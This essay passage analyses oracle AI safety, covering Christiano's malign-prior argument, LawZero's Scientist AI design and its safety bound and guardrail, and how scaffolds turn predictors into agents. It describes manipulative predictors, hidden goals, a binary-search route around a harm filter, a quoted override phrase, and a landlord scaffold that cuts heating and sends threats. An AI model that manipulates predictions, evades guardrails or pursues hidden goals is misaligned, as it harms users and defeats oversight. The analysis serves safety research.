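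Richens and colleagues describe oracles as "essentially world models", and note that their theorem proves that a world model exists inside the agent without showing how the agent uses it. A powerful oracle with no goals could still make an agent much easier to build, because a planner could use its accurate world model to pursue any well-defined goal.

### The universal prior

The other argument comes from a 2016 blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It concerns the universal prior, a way of assigning probabilities to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Each hypothesis is a computer program that could have generated the data, and a program L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L. The probability of a string of data is the total weight of the programs that output it. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives the example of 011011011, which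 should probably continue with 0, because a short program can repeat "011" indefinitely.

Suppose two programs, 100 and 110 bits long, have both reproduced all the data so far. The shorter one has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. If they disagree about the next bit and no other programs matter, the shorter program's answer gets a probability of 99.9%. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program that simulates a universe for billions of years gets more weight than a slightly longer one that finishes in a second.

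Christiano argued that this makes the universal prior "malign", meaning that agents inside some of the programs could manipulate its predictions. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs describe whole worlds, and intelligent life evolves in a few of them.
2. The inhabitants may realise that beings elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and may want to influence those decisions.
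3. They can arrange parts of their world so that the program's output matches what those beings observe until an important decision comes up, and then departs from it.
4. Such a program may be shorter than one that honestly describes the observers' own world and the location of their sensors.

A predictor using the universal prior would then weight the manipulators heavily, even if its data came from a thermometer and its only objective was accuracy.

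The last premise is perhaps the most surprising. An honest program has to pick out one sensor from everywhere in the universe, which takes a lot of information. The manipulators care only about places where someone makes important decisions, so they can ignore most locations, such as the insides of stars. Their program therefore needs less information to specify the sensor, though it also has to describe their own world.

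Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, tries to estimate how much information it would take to specify the inhabitants' world. He uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and instructions for reading out a cell might take about 16 bytes, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a world with intelligent inhabitants. By his estimate, the observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, so the description of the inhabitants' world would be short in comparison.

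But whether the manipulators' program outweighs the honest one depends on which is shorter. A difference of three bytes would give the shorter program about 17 million times the weight of the longer one. Xu's range is 990 bytes wide, so his estimates can't show which program would have more weight.

### Objections to the universal-prior argument

Xu argues that a program can predict accurately at first and give false predictions later without a separate instruction to switch. The program only has to describe the world, and the inhabitants then decide for themselves when to lie. Xu is replying to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that is accurate throughout.

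Critics also doubt that the inhabitants could know which part of their world the program reads out, since nothing they observe would reveal it. Supporters answer that the inhabitants could write the same message in many likely places. Their program would only need to match the data in fewer bits than a program that models the data's real source, which also has to specify where to look.

Limits on computation are a more serious problem. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, though computable approximations exist. The prior also depends on which universal computer runs the programs, because a program that is short on one may be long on another.

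*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the inhabitants couldn't simulate anyone using the exact prior, because their world runs on a computer too. They could only study people who use practical approximations. But these approximations favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe, including galaxies irrelevant to the prediction, is extremely slow. The inhabitants could therefore influence only the exact prior, whose users they couldn't study.

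A reader of that essay replied with the example of ten experts advising a government. One of them can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and take advantage of it, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, the inhabitants might understand a predictor well enough to manipulate it without simulating it in full.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains why he came to take the argument more seriously. The universal prior ignores that any real predictor runs on a computer inside the world it is predicting, and he thinks this might give manipulators an opening. But he lists many conditions that the manipulators' world would have to meet: it must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have plenty of computing power, and have inhabitants who care a lot about influencing other universes. He guesses that the universal prior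 probably isn't malign in practice.

One of Wyeth's readers proposed considering only programs below a certain length and running time. If one of these programs predicts the data accurately and is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's total loss can't exceed that program's by more than about 1,000 bits, however many predictions it makes. Another reader objected that a limit on the total doesn't ensure that any particular prediction is accurate. Giving a chance of one in a thousand to something that then happens adds about 10 bits to the loss, so the limit would allow around a hundred such errors, and a manipulator might need only one.

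Christiano's argument can't apply literally to today's networks, because simulating a world until a civilisation evolves would take far more computing than any of them uses. The reader who gave the example of the experts saw the argument as a special case of the worry about inner optimisers. A learning system that relies on whichever internal procedures have predicted best might come to depend on one with its own goal. In a real network, this again depends on whether training would produce such a procedure and keep it while it was still clumsy. LawZero argues that dangerous predictors of this kind are rare.

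## Can agents stay in the data if their statements are labelled?

LawZero's claim that dangerous predictors are rare is part of its case for a design called the Scientist AI. LawZero would keep agents' writing in the training data but label it as theirs. The predictor should then learn about people's goals the way a historian does, as facts that help explain what people said and did.

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed this design in 2025. One part of the system generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. They hoped it would speed up research and act as a check on AI agents. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a much more detailed version, with a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

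### Recording who said what

A model trained to continue human text learns to reproduce the writers' errors and purposes. But even when a sentence is false, it is true that a particular source wrote it at a particular time. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth but did write that it does.

Contextualization rewrites statements in the training data as records of who made them and when. If a shop's website contains the sentence "This herb cures migraine", the rewritten record might be "The shop's website stated on 4 March 2024: this herb cures migraine." Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. It is true even if the herb does nothing. Whether the herb works becomes a latent variable, a hidden yes-or-no fact that the predictor has to estimate from all the evidence.

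Bengio and colleagues use what they call factual syntax to state things outright, but only for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody ran, and proven statements. They treat everything else as a communication act by default, including greetings and opinions. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is true that somebody said it. The record that a person called torture wrong is also true on any theory of ethics. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the predictor would discover which moral claims are correct.

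Fornasiere and colleagues consider what would happen if the internet filled up with flat-Earth pages. An ordinary language model trained on them would start to repeat the claim. With contextualized data, the effect depends on why people wrote the pages. If members of a flat-Earth club would write the same thing whatever shape the Earth was, their pages are no evidence about its shape, however many there are. By contrast, a single reading from an instrument that is right 99% of the time multiplies the odds by 99. The records include the author, place and date so that the predictor can learn how closely each source's statements follow the facts.

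Labels can't make up for records that nobody published. In the earlier drug example, "The company reported 50 successes and 10 failures" would be accurate whether the drug usually works or it works half the time and the company hid most of the failures. To tell these cases apart, the predictor would need other evidence, such as a public register of trials. Bengio and colleagues assume that the data become informative enough as they grow, and that nobody has selected them to produce a particular effect.

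### Estimating what is true

The predictor takes a statement and any relevant context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor might return 0.05.

Training pushes the predictor towards the posterior, meaning the probabilities one should hold after updating prior beliefs on the data. The prior covers possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Each model then gains or loses weight depending on how well it explains the records. Suppose two theories of a drug remain. One has a weight of 80% and predicts side effects in 10% of patients, while the other has a weight of 20% and predicts them in 60%. The posterior probability of side effects is

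0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

A human scientist might want to run an experiment to find out which of the two theories is right, but Fornasiere and colleagues want a system that averages over them and has no drive to find out.

No computer could calculate this posterior exactly for statements about the whole world, so a neural network, the predictor, has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the predictor agrees with the posterior on every question. They also train a second component, the Explainer, to suggest hidden facts that may bear on the question. If somebody asks whether a bridge will collapse this year, the Explainer might suggest "the bolts have fatigue cracks". The predictor might give cracks a probability of 20%. If it puts the chance of collapse at 50% with cracks and 1% without them, the overall chance is 10.8%.

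Fornasiere and colleagues argue that nobody has to trust the Explainer, which suggests hidden facts, because the neutral predictor evaluates its suggestions, much as a careful reader can check a proof by an unreliable author. This works well if the predictor's probabilities are consistent, because they then average to the same answer whichever hidden facts the Explainer chooses. A real network will be somewhat inconsistent, so a bad choice of suggestions could still shift the answer.

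Bengio and colleagues also prove that overconfident answers become rare as training continues. An answer counts as overconfident if, for example, the predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% while the posterior gives it less than 90%. But the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. It doesn't address whether a network can do this in practice, which is the difficult part.

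### Keeping consequences out of training

Labelled data wouldn't be enough if training rewarded the predictor for what its answers caused. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on those consequences. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the model by how well their published forecasts turned out, the kind of selection that favoured the bank-run forecast.

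The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, because its training includes hypothetical ones such as "If the system announced 98%, what would be the chance of a bank run?" The answer has no effect on how training scores the announcement. If several forecasts would be self-consistent, the scaffold chooses among them by a rule that people can inspect. In the bank example, a rule that minimised predicted harm would choose 30%. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions as an open problem.

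The formal definition of consequence-invariance is stricter and uses relabelled futures. One such relabelling swaps heads and tails in every coin toss that hasn't happened yet. In general, an allowed relabelling leaves the past alone and replaces each future event with one that had the same prior probability. A training process is consequence-invariant if a predictor is as likely to turn into a given successor as the relabelled predictor is to turn into the relabelled successor. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior gives matching answers under every allowed relabelling.

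A marker that moves one step left or right at a time illustrates the definition. If the forecast probability of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the marker without ever being wrong. For example, it could bring the marker to position +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

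Because left and right are symmetric, a predictor that satisfies the definition and forecasts 75% at position −3 must forecast 25% at +3. Steering the marker to +5 requires 75% at both, so the definition excludes it. The definition still allows a predictor to steer the marker towards zero, because swapping left and right doesn't change that plan.

Few real choices are this symmetrical. For example, no obvious relabelling swaps a bank run with a calm day while keeping every prior probability the same, so the formal definition may not rule out a preference between them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, but they don't analyse how many there are. The simpler rule against rewarding consequences still applies, though they leave its exact relationship to the formal definition for future work.

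### Withholding an answer

A predictor with no preferences would estimate the yield of a poison just as it would estimate the chance of rain. The Scientist AI therefore has a guardrail, a check that uses the predictor's forecasts to decide whether to release an answer. The system's designers first specify a harmful event. The predictor then estimates how likely that event is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system gives no answer.

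The guardrail compares the two probabilities as log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a chosen threshold. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, and a 30% chance that releasing this number will cause harm. LawZero doesn't give the chance of harm if the answer is withheld, but if it were 1%, the log odds would rise from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. With a threshold of 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds, the guardrail would withhold the answer.

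Using log odds can let through an answer that adds a lot of risk and block one that adds very little. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 50% to 60% would add only 0.41 to the log odds and pass the same threshold. An answer that raised the chance from one in a billion to one in a million would add 6.9 and fail. Bengio and colleagues limit how extreme the probabilities in these formulas can be, which can prevent the second result but not the first. Designers would probably need to limit the total risk as well.

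Small increases can also add up. A thousand answers that each add 0.01 to the log odds of harm would all pass, but if their effects simply accumulate, together they add 10, enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance of harm into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing a risk budget for the whole deployment among the answers, but for now they assume that a guardrail using the true posterior would keep the total low enough. They also assume that silence is the cautious option, which may be false if a doctor needs an answer in an emergency.

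In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a more cautious rule. Only one theory is right, and it isn't known which, so averaging all the theories' forecasts could hide a danger that only the right one predicts. They instead multiply each theory's posterior weight by the harm it predicts, and use the forecast of the theory with the largest product.

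Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict a 1%, 50% and 100% chance of harm. Multiplying each weight by its prediction gives 0.9%, 4.5% and 1%, which add up to an average forecast of 6.4%. The cautious rule uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product, which is the second, so it puts the risk at 50%. With enough independent observations, the true chance of harm will provably be no higher than the figure this rule gives, as long as the true theory had some weight to begin with. The newer guardrail uses the predictor's overall estimate, which is closer to the average, and relies on a conservative threshold.

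### The safety bound

The guardrail depends on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so dangerous answers could get through if the predictor consistently underestimated harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They calculate the increase from the posterior because the true probabilities are unknown.

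Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The definitions of R_shell and C_bad sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors' internal numbers are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band.

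The proof bounds the dangerous share of each band. Before training, this share is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell. Because this bound holds in every band, it also holds for the average over bands, whichever bands training tends to reach.

| R_shell | C_bad | Limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 10 | One in 100 million |
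| One in a billion | 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 100%, so no protection |

These values are only illustrations, because nobody can calculate either term for a real system. The theorem is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking both terms are small.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and a guardrail using the posterior would be safe, then the trained system becomes safe in the limit. This result doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before convergence, and any real predictor would be imperfect.

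### Are dangerous predictors rare at every level of loss?

Serious harm usually takes more than one mistake. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 healthy users. For this to happen, the guardrail must wrongly approve a reply at 100 conversation turns for each user, which is 10,000 mistakes in all. If 1% of predictors in a loss band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

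They stress that the theorem doesn't assume mistakes are independent, and real mistakes wouldn't be. A neural network uses the same internal machinery for similar questions, so if it had learned that flattery is harmless, it might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason. If even one predictor in a million in some band had this flaw, R_shell would be at least one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with widespread errors has a higher loss and so belongs to a different band. But a narrow blind spot may add very little to the loss. Suppose the loss is an average penalty, as in pretraining, and questions about harm carry 1% of the weight. If one in 10,000 of those questions concerned flattery, and the predictor's penalty on each was 5 too high, its loss would rise by only 0.000005. Bengio and colleagues require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight.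 This helps, but every kind of harm would need enough weight within that category.

An appendix to their paper gives a geometric argument for rarity. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. Suppose the space has a million dimensions, 10,000 of which affect a certain harm. If the errors point in a random direction, on average about 1% of their total squared size falls in the harmful dimensions. The chance that at least half of it does is less than one in 10^350,000.

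The calculation shows how strongly high dimensions favour safety if errors point in random directions. But neither training nor a network's architecture makes the directions of errors random. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection could collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can vary widely without changing its loss.

Measuring R_shell would also be hard. Most randomly initialised networks answer almost at random, so we can't infer much from their harmlessness about the rare ones that happen to predict well. The theorem also depends on the share of dangerous networks among those good predictors. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow ranges of loss, perhaps with sampling methods from statistical physics. The search could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the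 claim even if it found none.

### Could training favour them by accident?

The argument for a small C_bad is that training gets no signal that distinguishes dangerous predictors from safe ones, so nothing steers it towards the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if those predictors share a feature that improves accuracy.

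Planning is one feature that might do this. Suppose that, before training, one in a billion predictors in a certain band contains a general planner, and one in a thousand of those is dangerous. The dangerous share is then one in a trillion. If planning helps with prediction, training might produce a predictor with a planner half the time. If one in a thousand of these is still dangerous, the dangerous share rises to one in 2,000. C_bad is therefore 500 million in this example, even though training never rewarded any consequence.

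A planner doesn't need to have goals about the world, so the figure of one in a thousand could be far too high. The example only shows that consequence-invariance by itself doesn't keep C_bad small. Whether C_bad is small depends partly on whether inner optimisers arise and survive training, which is unresolved.

The appendix includes this effect in a more detailed bound. In each loss band, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most e raised to the sum of four terms. The first is negative and measures how rare dangerous predictors are. The others measure how much the features favoured by training reveal about danger, how far the starting networks are biased towards it, and how many patterns of error would cause the harm. If the first term is −100 and the others are 40, 10 and 20, the bound is e^−30, or about one in ten trillion. If the first term is only −60, the sum is positive, so the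 bound is above 1 and therefore useless.

Researchers could at least test this version by taking predictors with similar losses and checking whether anything visible to the training program, such as the size of its updates, helps identify the dangerous ones. If it did, training might also be able to favour the dangerous predictors.

### Can the posterior itself be wrong about harm?

Even a perfect match to the posterior guarantees safety only if the posterior probability of harm is high enough for the guardrail to act on. Suppose a new material slowly releases a poison, but the data contain no evidence of this. The posterior probability of harm would be close to zero, and the guardrail would let through instructions for making the material. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an honest error, which their theorem doesn't cover.

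The prior favours short descriptions and allows programs of any length, so it resembles the universal prior. Christiano argued that the universal prior could give weight to worlds whose inhabitants manipulate predictions. If this prior did too, training the model to match the posterior more closely wouldn't remove the bias, because the posterior itself would be biased.

Bengio and colleagues respond to a more general form of this worry, in which the posterior explains the data by a hidden malicious agent. They argue that users could find that agent by querying the predictor for its explanations. They also expect a posterior that assigns high probability to a malicious agent to predict harm from it, which would make the guardrail stricter. This is persuasive if the explanation has to be put into words and the predictor evaluates its consequences accurately, but neither condition is certain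 to hold. In Christiano's argument, the manipulators would choose which predictions are false, possibly including those about harm.

### Would "true" come to mean true?

The Scientist AI also depends on the predictor learning the difference between "this is true" and "people say this is true". Direct measurements help teach this difference in chemistry or astronomy, but nearly all the records in history or politics are statements people made.

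Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to consider whether a claim is true whenever somebody asserts it. Suppose three laboratories test a compound, each is right 90% of the time, and the compound is as likely to be toxic as not. A predictor that treats the reports as unrelated gives three reports of "toxic" a probability of 12.5%. One that includes whether the compound is actually toxic as a hidden fact gives them 36.5%. Including the hidden fact makes the records easier to predict, so training should favour it.

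But "most chemists would conclude that the compound is toxic" could be the hidden fact instead, and it would explain the three reports just as well. The two explanations give different answers only when chemists all make the same mistake, and those are the cases in which an honest oracle would be most valuable. Labelling a variable "the compound is toxic" doesn't guarantee that the network uses it to represent toxicity.

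In reply, Bengio and colleagues argue that facts usually cause beliefs, rather than the reverse. A single fact can explain statements by many authors in many languages, along with measurements and logical consequences. A variable with a slightly different meaning should not fit all of these and should need a longer description. They also expect the structure of language to extend the distinction from fields with measurements to fields without them.

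This seems reasonable for chemistry, where a false belief sooner or later conflicts with a measurement. It is much less convincing for a politician's motives, because nobody can observe motives directly. A guardrail might need to estimate such things, such as whether a user intends to poison somebody. Bengio and colleagues present their claims here as assumptions that researchers should test. They suggest comparing answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for the fact or for what people say. They also suggest checking that answers stay the same when someone rephrases or translates the question.

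The underlying problem is getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, which AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a model monitors a chemical tank, and somebody tapes over the gauge so that it always reads "full". The model may represent both the tape and the falling level. When asked whether the tank is full, it could report the real level or what an inspector who trusted the gauge would believe. A model that reports the real level and a model that reports the inspector's belief would have given identical answers in training if the inspectors' conclusions had always been right.

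In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio presented the Scientist AI as a way to ask in ordinary language what a model believes. The 2026 paper makes the more cautious claim that the design solves only part of the problem. The Explainer has to put the facts it relies on into words, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. But the network may also hold information that it can't express in words, which the Explainer wouldn't reveal.

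Bengio and colleagues think their safety bound holds without a full solution, because a dangerous predictor would still have to make many coordinated errors. But the tank example suggests that one simple rule could produce all of those errors. A model that always reports what a careful inspector would believe will be wrong wherever inspectors can be fooled. Such a model might be far more common among accurate predictors than a calculation that treats the errors as independent would suggest.

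### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) shows that greater accuracy means greater safety for harm that arises because the predictor itself departs from the posterior in a coordinated way. The paper's claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety is broader than the theorem supports.

The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover systems in which several predictors interact, or agentic systems that use the predictor as a component. Designers have to choose the harmful event themselves, and Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question and don't resolve it.

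The theorem doesn't cover deliberate attacks either, though the design may give some protection. A document containing the words "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system only as a record that somebody wrote them. An attacker could still target the labelling program or plant false records throughout the training data.

Contextualization doesn't stop the predictor from simulating agents, either. Bengio and colleagues point out that users could in principle recover ordinary text prediction by asking it how likely each word is to come next in a given author's text. They could then use the answers to simulate that author word by word.

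Fornasiere and colleagues think a safe public version might need only two restrictions. Users could ask only about facts, and they couldn't ask how agents would behave, because "what would an expert chemist do to make this drug?" is a request for instructions. The training data would still include agents. Strictly applied, the second restriction would also block a forecast of how many patients will stop taking their pills.

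### What LawZero has built

The Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm. A working algorithm would have to process trillions of words, identify who is speaking when a novel quotes a letter, and decide whether a table contains measurements or someone's claims about them. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors and suggest making the predictor less confident, or having it give no answer, where the data are doubtful.

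In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that they were testing each component at increasing scale. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a complete Scientist AI, or any experiment showing that contextualized data make a model less goal-directed.

Money limits what LawZero can try. According to Wiblin's summary, it had raised about $35 million, while a model at the scale of the leading companies' systems would cost billions. Bengio hopes to persuade governments or companies to pay for one. When he launched LawZero, he said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If he is right, a small demonstration model could support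 the method but couldn't guard the most capable agents.

TRT World also reports that LawZero planned to start from open-source AI models. That would be much cheaper than training from scratch, but the 2026 paper specifies that the predictor must not start from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already learned to imitate people from unlabelled text, and the safety bound assumes a network that has seen only contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues think retraining an existing model could still provide evidence about whether the approach improves safety and reasoning.

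Detailed independent criticism of the 2026 paper also seems scarce so far. Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late because other AI systems are advancing quickly. In a fairly small early test, researchers could train two models of the same size on the same text, one with labels and one without, and compare how often each repeats a popular falsehood when asked for the facts. They could also give both models Tice and colleagues' questions about misaligned choices, to see whether labelling affects more than factual accuracy.

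## Does an oracle stay non-agentic once people use it?

Even if LawZero builds a predictor with no preference about what its answers cause, someone could still make it part of an agent with a few lines of ordinary code, without retraining it.

### An oracle in a loop

Imagine a landlord who wants a tenant to leave. The landlord writes a scaffold that can send letters, make payments, order repairs and control the heating. Every day it goes through four steps:

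1. List the available actions.
2. For each action, ask the oracle how likely the tenant is to move out within a month if the program takes it.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Record what happened and include the record in the next day's questions.

The oracle might give these forecasts:

| Action | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the roof | 3% | 3% |
| Offer the tenant $2,000 to leave | 30% | 30% |
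| Send a threatening letter | 35% | 45% |
| Turn off the heating | 60% | 20% |

On Monday, the program turns off the heating, and the tenant buys an electric heater. Tuesday's forecasts take the heater into account, so the program sends a threatening letter instead. It will keep changing tactics until the tenant leaves.

The goal is in the scaffold, because step 2 specifies an outcome and step 3 picks the action that makes that outcome most likely. The oracle only forecasts what each action would cause. If a tenants' charity changed "highest" to "lowest" in step 3, the program would repair the roof, and the oracle's forecasts would be the same. The oracle is still non-agentic, but the whole system adapts when an action stops working, so the system counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

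The loop also bypasses one of the Scientist AI's precautions. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to be stateless, meaning it keeps no record of earlier questions, which makes it harder for it to pursue a strategy across many answers. But in the landlord's system, the scaffold keeps that record. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system may be agentic as a whole even if its predictor isn't.

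An oracle's own advice could lead people to build such a loop. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of all the user's resources, including the AI itself. If a delivery company asks how to cut its delivery times, the most accurate answer may be to let the oracle direct the vans, and the oracle can give this answer without wanting to direct them.

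### Questions that return a plan

The landlord's program compares single actions. To find the best ten-day plan with four possible actions a day, it would have to compare about a million sequences (4¹⁰). It would take much less computation to have the oracle predict what an experienced and ruthless landlord would do next. If the oracle can predict such people well enough, its answer will be the next step of a good plan, even though the oracle doesn't have the goal of making the plan work.

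LawZero proposes limiting a public version to facts and barring questions about how agents would behave. Those restrictions would block this question. A second copy of the system would filter out forbidden questions and any whose answers are likely to cause serious harm. Fornasiere and colleagues also expect that somebody will have to restrict and regulate access to the full system.

The ban on questions about agents would make the oracle much less useful. Fornasiere and colleagues' examples of what people might ask the Scientist AI include whether a spacecraft will reach orbit and whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions. The ban doesn't affect the spacecraft question. But a fuel tax, for example, reduces emissions only if people drive less or buy different cars, so the policy question is largely about how agents will behave.

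LawZero could allow forecasts about large groups and ban questions about what a skilled individual would do. That rule would still allow the question about the fuel tax, but some questions would be hard to classify, such as what most successful companies do when a rival cuts its prices. The system's filter would also need an exemption, because estimating the harm from an answer requires predicting what people will do with it.

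Users could also extract a plan without mentioning an agent. Suppose somebody has a list of 1,024 procedures for making a poison and asks whether the most effective one is in the first half of the list. By halving the list each time, they would find it in ten questions, all about chemistry. The filter for harmful answers would have to catch this, so the ban on questions about agents adds less protection than it seems to.

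### Goals that people can read

LawZero doesn't object to all agency. It calls the agency in the landlord's system explicit, because anyone who inspects the code can see the loop. Implicit agency is hidden in the trained network, and LawZero compares producing such a network to training an animal.

Explicit agency should be easier to oversee. A reviewer could read the landlord's program, see that it tries to make a tenant leave, and remove the heating from its list of actions. The reviewer could also limit it to five rounds or require a person to approve each letter. Nobody can make edits like these to a goal spread across billions of internal numbers.

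Bengio and colleagues therefore require every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria, such as accuracy on fixed data or the predicted risk of harm. They say this requirement is enough for their own analysis and leave the rules for more capable agents to future work.

A scaffold's code can be readable without stating its goal, though. If the landlord's scaffold just queries the oracle for what an experienced landlord would do and then does it, no line of the code mentions making the tenant leave. That goal comes from how the oracle models experienced landlords, so a reviewer would have to examine the oracle's answers as well as the code. A scaffold can also call a separate AI model that is an agent, and that model's goals may be hidden.

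A goal can also come from the way a company runs its product. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen reconsiders Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example of a tool. Millions of drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and their phones report the result. Branwen assumes that Google also constantly tests different versions on its users and keeps the ones that increase use. He therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent".

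Even if Branwen is right about the testing, Karnofsky's description of the route-finding program could be correct. The program that scores routes wouldn't need to prefer one outcome to another, because the company would steer outcomes by choosing among versions of it. An auditor who read only the program wouldn't see how the company chose.

### Where the guarantee stops

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on LawZero's work, argues that the case for a non-agentic predictor holds only as long as nobody builds a scaffold that gives it goals. Training can't prevent someone from building one. The note calls keeping scaffolds away "a governance commitment, not a property of the artifact".

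The note wrongly quotes LawZero as conceding that the Scientist AI "can easily be given goal-directedness through deployment scaffolding". In Fornasiere and colleagues' overview, those words describe an ordinary language model. But Bengio and colleagues make much the same concession about their own design in the abstract of the 2026 paper, where they write that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

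Their safety bound does cover one simple scaffold, the guardrail that withholds dangerous answers. But the guardrail is ordinary code around the network, so anyone who obtained a copy of the network could run it without the guardrail or put it in the landlord's loop.

The note identifies a similar gap in the cautious harm estimate that Bengio and others proposed in 2024, which is guaranteed only if the true theory is among those the system considers. For a system that answers questions about anything, checking this condition would mean checking that its picture of the world is good enough to predict harm, which is what people wanted the guarantee to establish. According to the note, mathematicians could probably narrow this gap, for instance by proving bounds that tolerate slightly wrong theories. The note describes the scaffold problem as harder because no theorem about training can stop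 people from adding a scaffold.

This criticism seems right, but it applies to almost any component. Certifying a steel beam doesn't stop anyone from building a bad bridge with it. The certificate is still useful, because an engineer who trusts the beam can concentrate on the design of the bridge. Similarly, if a predictor has no hidden goals, overseers can concentrate on who has access to it and what code those people run around it.

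Controlling access would be difficult. A company that keeps the oracle on its own servers could look for customers who report results and ask what to do next, but a doctor treating a patient would do the same. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Branwen reproduces, Bostrom also warns that an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. The people who control access might therefore be the ones who misuse the oracle.

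### Why agents may win in the market

A person could approve every action before it happens, as Karnofsky intended. Branwen argues that this will make the system too slow to compete. Suppose an AI takes ten seconds to propose a trade and a person takes ten seconds to approve it. Making the AI a hundred times faster reduces the total only from 20 seconds to 10.1. However fast the AI gets, the ten-second approval keeps the whole system from becoming more than twice as fast, while a rival that skips approval gets the full hundredfold speedup.

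The person may also stop adding anything. Branwen describes chess tournaments in which human players worked with computers. At first the humans chose most of the moves, and later they chose among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, sometimes just a misplaced click, increasingly decided the games. People who trust a system also check it less, so their approval becomes a formality.

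Branwen reports that YouTube once chose recommendations by predicting the next video a user would watch, then switched to a system trained by reinforcement learning, which took into account the later effects of its recommendations. YouTube was now rewarding the system for influencing people. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state".

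Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings at which a reaction starts. If the chemist uses each result to choose the next setting, ten tests are enough, because each one halves the range. With settings chosen at random, the chemist would probably need hundreds of tests to find the exact one.

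The Go program AlphaGo shows a further advantage of acting. It reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Programs trained only on human games can respond badly to moves so poor that no human in the data played them. A program that explores will have encountered such moves and learned to answer them.

Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only how well the two could perform, not how much each would cost to train or how far people could trust it.

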